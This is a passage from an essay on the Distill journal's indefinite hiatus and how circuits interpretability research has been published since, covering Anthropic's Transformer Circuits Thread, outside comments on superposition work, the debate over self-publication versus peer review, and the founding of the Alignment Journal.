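The editors defended such articles by pointing out that few people had both the skill and the wish to write in this way, so many of those who did ended up on the staff, some after first writing for Distill. Each article involved a great deal of experimentation with a new form, and the editors suspected that for every critic there were many happy readers who said nothing. They still kept several of their own articles out of the journal to avoid looking corrupt, although they believed readers would have valued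 them.

Readers' satisfaction only partly answers the criticism, because readers can judge whether an article is good but not whether the journal would have accepted it from a stranger, or what it rejected. A better defense, which the editors did not make, is that the journal came to depend less on its founders. Olah or Carter is an author of seven of the first ten entries in Distill's list, but of only five of the 18 that follow the August 2018 update, excluding the hiatus announcement. However, this count treats each thread as a single entry, and the Circuits thread alone contained nine articles.

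Several volunteers burned out. The editors attributed this partly to conflicting goals, since they wanted to help people whom they then had to reject, and to write beautiful articles while running an independent venue. They also blamed unachievable goals. In the early years, an editor often spent 50 hours or more improving someone else's article, about as much work as writing a short one, and readers never saw that work. The editors had never settled how much they owed to people who submitted articles, so they always felt they were falling short.

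Olah had worked to this standard before the journal existed. When Distill launched, Olah (2017) wrote on his own blog that most of his articles had taken 50 to 200 hours, and that he felt he had to match their quality every time. He gave this as a reason for moving his work to Distill, but he evidently felt the same pressure there.

It's hard to tell how far the journal form was responsible, because unpaid work on top of a demanding job exhausts people in many kinds of organization, and the editors did not discuss what paid staff might have changed. In online discussions of the hiatus, one commenter thought that such a journal needed at least two full-time editors. Another thought the standards had been too high, and that Distill could have published ordinary research papers with runnable code, plain writing and ugly diagrams. Full-time editors would have relieved the overwork but would still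 have had to reject the people they mentored. Both problems would have eased with lower standards, but the journal would have lost most of what made it distinctive.

### The case for self-publication

Distill's editors expected most research to move to self-publication, in which authors post their work online without needing a journal to accept it. Physicists and machine-learning researchers already did this with preprints. For interactive articles, the editors imagined a "Distill Arxiv", after the preprint server arXiv, or a separate website for each article.

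This was a change of mind about one of the journal's original purposes, giving co-authors neutral ground. At the launch, Olah had argued that even an organization's blog shuts out collaborators from elsewhere. By 2021 the editors had seen a simpler solution from David Ha, a researcher who used Distill's free template to publish joint articles, each on its own website. Such a site is neutral ground too, but it leaves the authors to handle everything else a journal provides. Oderinwale notes that the permanent identifiers used in citations require fees, stable hosting and regular upkeep, and that academic search engines tend to favor PDFs from journals.

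Peer review was harder to give up, and the editors acknowledged that it had several benefits. It can stop misinformation and results that nobody can reproduce. It spares researchers from reading papers that aren't worth their time, gives junior researchers feedback they may not get elsewhere, and can push rival groups to engage with one another's criticism. It may also be fairer when authors and reviewers don't know each other's names.

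The editors doubted that ordinary review was an efficient way to get these benefits. For every paper on something like COVID, where an error could harm the public, there are thousands read only by the few specialists who would also review them. It was also unclear how many errors reviewers catch. The editors preferred to concentrate review on important or controversial papers. They also thought that authors often got better comments by asking colleagues informally. In a journal's review, the authors have the most at stake but the least control, and overworked reviewers have no reason to hurry. Authors who organize their own review do it quickly, and their colleagues try to help rather than act as gatekeepers.

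The argument about incentives is persuasive for authors who have the right colleagues. Newcomers without them lose the most, as the editors' point about junior researchers implies. Authors who choose their critics can also avoid the severe ones and ignore the criticism they receive. One case at Distill counts against this argument, because an anonymous reviewer found two substantial errors in Goh's article on momentum.

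The editors' most interesting evidence came from the discussion article on adversarial examples. They reported that reviewers would put in "orders of magnitude more energy" when a paper mattered to the community and their comments would count as a scientific contribution. This supports concentrated review but fits poorly with the rest of the essay. The commenters worked hard partly because their writing would be published and recognized, and a journal did the commissioning, editing and publishing. Credit from a venue seems to have motivated these researchers, even if their universities did not value it.

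### Closing the journal

The editors could have kept running Distill at a lower standard, and they believed they had already begun to. They had imagined a quick review process in which editors worked closely with authors, but exhaustion had made it slow and much like any other journal's. They were no longer sure it was worth the authors' time. They also feared running Distill half-heartedly might discourage someone better from starting a similar project. People discussing the future of publishing kept citing the journal as a model, so continuing it meant promoting an approach the editors no longer believed in.

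Distill's editors considered finding successors but decided against it. They felt that much of the journal's value lay in showing what one "weird and idiosyncratic vision" looked like, and they wanted to preserve that. This is more a matter of taste than an argument, and it fits poorly with their hope that other people might do better. The two positions are consistent only if someone was willing to start without the journal's name, readers or reputation, and four years later Oderinwale found that no successor had appeared. She attributes this to each article having needed a subject specialist, a visualization expert and a web developer, and to the small team never having made its methods easy enough to copy. She proposes building a stock of reusable explanations and diagrams that authors could embed in their own articles.

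During the hiatus, papers already under review could still appear, existing threads could continue, and the editors might occasionally publish commentary. The template remained free, and the editors suggested that authors publish their own work or submit it to VISxAI, a workshop on visual explanations of AI. After the hiatus announcement, Distill's list of articles shows two introductions to graph neural networks, which process data about connected things such as molecules or social networks. The last issue in Distill's records for librarians is Volume 6, Issue 9, for September 2021. The break was meant to last one year but never ended, and on its page for authors Distill describes itself as on "indefinite hiatus" and closed to submissions.

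## Circuits research and its publication after Distill, 2021–2026

In December 2021, less than six months after Distill stopped taking submissions, the AI company Anthropic, which Olah had co-founded that year, opened a website for its circuits research called the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. In the introduction, the team wrote that Distill's Circuits thread had inspired the project and that they would previously have submitted such work to Distill. With the journal on hiatus, they followed David Ha's practice of simply making a website.

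Distill's Circuits thread had examined a network that classifies photographs. The new site covers transformers, the type of network used in chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude.

### The first paper

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) began with the smallest transformers that were useful to study. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds its results to those numbers. Some layers consist of attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one.

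Because each layer only adds to the list, the whole calculation can be multiplied out into a sum of separate paths from input to output. For a model with one layer of attention heads and nothing else, the sum is

Id ⊗ *W*ᵤ*W*ₑ + Σₕ *A*ʰ ⊗ (*W*ᵤ*W*ʰₒᵥ*W*ₑ)

The factor before each ⊗ acts across positions in the text, and the factor after it acts on the numbers for each token. *W*ₑ turns a token into numbers, and *W*ᵤ turns numbers into predictions. The first term uses only the current token (Id means that nothing moves between positions), so it can at most learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each head *h* adds its own term. *A*ʰ gives how much the head attends to each earlier token, and the part in parentheses gives how that attention affects the prediction. For example, if "keep" came earlier and the current word is "in", a head can make "mind" more likely.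 Researchers can calculate all of this from the weights.

In a model with two layers, heads can build on one another's results, and Elhage and colleagues found heads that they called induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed it. If a story has mentioned Velda Quist, the model can predict "Quist" the next time "Velda" appears.

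These models were much simpler than the ones people use. They had at most two layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3, and lacked the layers of ordinary neurons that alternate with attention layers in a full transformer. Elhage and colleagues had made much less progress with those layers and called this a major weakness. *Transformer Circuits*, a forum post about the launch, still called the work the most exciting progress in interpretability since Distill's Circuits thread. It left open how such simple parts combine to produce the more complex behavior of large models.

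### What changed with the move

The new site kept most of what a reader of Distill would have noticed.

| | Distill | Transformer Circuits Thread |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Interactive web articles | Interactive web articles, with videos and exercises at the launch |
| Credit | Notes on what each author contributed | The same |
| Decision to publish | Editors, or an acting editor if they had a conflict of interest; in threads, mainly the participants | Anthropic's team |
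| Outside criticism | Public reviews of ordinary articles | Comments that the authors invite |
| Ownership | Meant as neutral ground, though Google owned the web address | Anthropic |

Carter eventually joined Olah there too. In April 2024 both signed a notice in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) advertising jobs on the team.

The loss of editors affected circuits research less than the table suggests, because participants had already made most of the decisions in Distill's threads. But researchers no longer had an uninvolved editor who could settle disagreements.

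The loss of a neutral venue was more serious. Each of Ha's websites had stood alone, whereas Anthropic used the method to build a permanent site for one company's research. The introduction mentioned possible collaborations with other institutions, and one of the site's best-known papers has a co-author from Harvard. But an academic who publishes there is still contributing to Anthropic's website, which is the problem a neutral venue was supposed to solve.

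### Outside comments on "Toy Models of Superposition"

Distill's Circuits thread had left superposition, the storing of more features than a network has neurons, as an unsolved difficulty. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built networks small enough to show this happening. Each one receives a list of features *x*, compresses it into a shorter list *h*, and tries to recover the original:

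*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and *b* is an adjustment the network learns. In the smallest case, the network has to store two features in one number. If the weights are 1 and −1 and *b* is zero, then *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. When only the second feature is present, at a strength of 0.6, *h* is −0.6. The network then correctly returns 0.6 for the second feature and, because ReLU removes the negative number, 0 for the first. But when both features are present, at 0.8 and 0.6, *h* is 0.2 and the network returns 0.2 and 0. The method therefore works well only for features that rarely occur together. In the experiments, networks with the ReLU stored more features than they had numbers to store them in once the features became rare enough, while networks without it never did.

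Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the paper and published their comments with it, crediting the idea to Distill's Circuits thread and discussion article. In this respect Anthropic carried out Distill's plan for threads better than Distill had. Researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and the non-profit Redwood Research reported repeating some of the main experiments.

Tom McGrath of DeepMind also solved the two-feature case exactly, leaving out *b*, and found a solution that Elhage and colleagues had missed. Both weights are about 1/√2, and the network returns the average of the two features for each of them. With features of 0.8 and 0.6 it returns 0.7 twice, which is much closer to the true values than 0.2 and 0. McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime, which occurs when both features matter and are often present. Elhage and colleagues replied that they hadn't realized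 this could happen unless the features were correlated.

Kshitij Sachan of Redwood found that the conditions under which superposition appeared looked quite different when he replaced ReLU with other functions, so the paper's diagrams can't be assumed to apply to other kinds of network. Three researchers at the company Conjecture described early work on undoing superposition with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at a time. Anthropic used sparse autoencoders in two major papers, in 2023 and 2024.

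These comments improved the paper but tested it less severely than Distill's discussion article had tested its subject. The authors chose commenters with whom they had already discussed the results, and authors making that choice are unlikely to seek out a critic like Nakkiran. Two of the paper's authors wrote one of the comments, and one of the three people who signed another was also an author.

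### Circuits Updates and HeadVis

In May 2023 the team began publishing *Circuits Updates*, collections of short notes on work in progress. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated record of the site's posts, lists 19 updates through June 2026. The team asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's few minutes of remarks at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper", and doubts it will ever write papers on some of them.

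Distill had started threads partly so that authors would not hold back early results, and the updates have an even lower bar for publication. The lead item in Anthropic's May 2026 *Circuits Updates* concerns steering, which means turning a feature up or down to change what a model does. Steering with many features has little effect. Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether steering with it will work. This finding is useful to anyone choosing features to steer with, but it is small and would have been an awkward fit for an ordinary Distill article. The disadvantage of publishing such notes is that, if no paper follows, a preliminary note remains the only account of the result.

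Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* now name an editor for each item. Harish Kamath edited the May item, which lists Nick Turner as an author, and Turner edited an item in the June update (2026) that lists Kamath as an author. Colleagues who edit each other's work can make a note clearer and catch mistakes, but they are not independent in the way Distill's acting editors were meant to be.

The site still publishes interactive work. In March 2025 Anthropic published two long papers there on tracing the steps a model takes to answer a prompt. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) was delighted that neither was a PDF, praised their "glorious mobile friendly HTML pages" and asked for more. HeadVis, published on 4 May 2026, is an interactive tool for studying what attention heads do, which the site's first paper had analyzed in small models. Anthropic built HeadVis to help its own researchers find things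 out, whereas most of Distill's diagrams helped readers follow something the author already understood.

Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring the insides of language models, featured HeadVis on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, and announced updates to it in July 2026. In October, Neuronpedia released more interactive tools in collaboration with the MIT Media Lab.

### The case against publishing one's own research

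Kent Anderson asked who decided what went into Distill. That question applies even more strongly to Anthropic's site, because the company pays the researchers, owns the site and sells the models they study. OpenAI likewise publishes "informal updates" from its own team on its *Alignment Research Blog*.

In 2026, the founders of the Alignment Journal, a new journal for research on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), set out the case against this kind of publishing. In their plans for the journal, they grouped technical reports from research organizations with preprints and forum posts, which they said appear very quickly and in a few cases receive deep scrutiny. But they said the feedback is uneven and hard for outsiders to interpret, and all but the most popular work often gets no expert review. They added that experts have little reason to review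 such work because universities regard this reviewing as informal and don't reward it.

Distill's editors had already given the main reply, that authors who organize their own review get faster and more helpful comments. The comments on "Toy Models" support this claim. Outsiders can also test a method after publication. For example, in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire tried Anthropic's 2025 tracing method on a case where the answer was already known.

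This reply works for toy models and for methods, which anyone with modest resources can try, but it is weaker for findings about Claude. The network in Distill's Circuits thread was public, so a skeptical reader could examine the same curve detectors. Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, so outsiders can only look for similar results in other models. In a July 2026 paper, for instance, the company said that Claude has a small, privileged set of representations that it can report on and reason with, on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. Because this is a striking claim about a commercial product, the paper seems to be among the important or controversial ones on which Distill's editors wanted reviewers to concentrate.

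### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal's founders wanted to keep the speed of self-publication and add expert review. They invited selected authors first. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October 2026 that it was open for submissions. That day its front page listed four papers under review, which needed nine reviewers in total and had three.

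The journal pays its reviewers. Its plans suggested roughly $500 to $2,000 per review, and gave one possible scale:

- $100, plus $20 for each page
- double that sum for an excellent review
- $100 for each week before a four-week deadline
- $300 for writing a public summary of the review

A reviewer who delivered an ordinary review of a 20-page paper a week early would earn $600. Reviewers stay anonymous while they work, but the journal publishes their names by default if it accepts the paper.

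The summary, at first called a reviewer abstract, tells readers what a paper contributes and where it is weak. The founders tried it on the proceedings of a 2025 conference. One paper modeled how a network might divide its limited capacity between circuits for single tasks and circuits that help with every task. In his summary, Rif Saurous pointed out that nothing in the model learns, and that the paper doesn't explain why many general circuits suddenly appear above a certain size. Readers get the benefit of the review in a few paragraphs, whereas in Distill's public issue trackers they had to follow the whole argument.

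Authors who can't accept the summary and can't persuade the reviewers or editors to change it can still withdraw the paper, and the criticism disappears with it. Since the journal announces papers under review, people could at least notice that one was missing.

"The Distill post-mortem is well taken," the founders wrote, and they separated some of the roles that had exhausted Distill's editors. Editors manage the discussion, paid reviewers do the detailed reading, and the journal has people in charge of operations and software. However, the founders planned to pay reviewers but not editors, and the editors who burned out at Distill were volunteers.

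The Alignment Journal is unlikely to become the new home of circuits research. In September 2026 it said that a submission's main claim should still matter without any particular model or dataset. Its editors reject without review interpretability papers that report findings about a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. They would therefore probably reject Anthropic's long 2025 study of the mechanisms inside one version of Claude and most of Distill's Circuits thread. "Toy Models" would have a better chance because it offers a theory of when superposition occurs.

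The rule is reasonable because companies replace their models quickly, and a description of one may be of little use once it is gone. But "Zoom In" had compared the study of circuits to early cell biology, where people had to look at many cells before they could say much about cells in general. In a March 2024 note, Anthropic's team suggested that qualitative work may be more central to interpretability than researchers are used to in other fields. If the team is right, this journal won't consider many of the papers that most need outside review.

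### Distillation after Distill

The founders' vocabulary has outlasted the journal. In 2020 Greydanus praised Distill for "repaying research debt", by which he meant collecting the important ideas from a literature full of papers that were badly written, soon outdated or wrong. His use of the term is slightly broader than that of Olah and Carter, who were concerned with good ideas that had been badly explained.

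"Distillation" became the usual word among alignment researchers for rewriting somebody else's result so that more people can understand it. (In machine learning, it also means training a small model to imitate a larger one.) Newcomers often hear that they should start by writing a distillation. One forum writer spent about three days distilling a single post, although the mathematics had taken only two or three hours to understand, and used about two hours of the original author's time. Counting eight hours a day, that is 26 hours of work, so the distillation would have to save 13 readers two hours each to make up for the time spent on it. The writer was still dissatisfied with it and thought the original point might have been fairly obvious.

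Whether a paper counts as distilled also depends on the reader. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper on how training might produce systems with goals of their own, described ideas that many alignment researchers already used. One alignment researcher considered it among the most valuable distillations in the field, but a newcomer who had written a distillation of its first part found the original's sentences hard to read.

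Olah and Carter had complained that this work earned no credit and offered no career. Both problems have eased slightly. The Alignment Journal doesn't insist on strict novelty and will accept "insightful translational and synthesis work" that meets its other standards. Outside research, the software company ngrok hired Sam Rose, who makes interactive explanations, as a developer educator. Willison calls Rose's first large piece for the company one of the clearest introductions to the basics of how language models work.

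It is harder to establish whether AI has made interactive articles much cheaper to produce. Willison applied the tag for interactive explanations to a February 2026 post about "cognitive debt", which builds up when programmers no longer understand their software's core code. The tag suggests a use for such explanations but gives no figures for what they cost. The Alignment Journal's founders found that language models had made it much easier to convert a manuscript into a web page than a year or two earlier, but authors demand very high accuracy, and the models were still unreliable about appearance. The founders decided against interactive diagrams, which they thought would take a lot of effort for a modest benefit.
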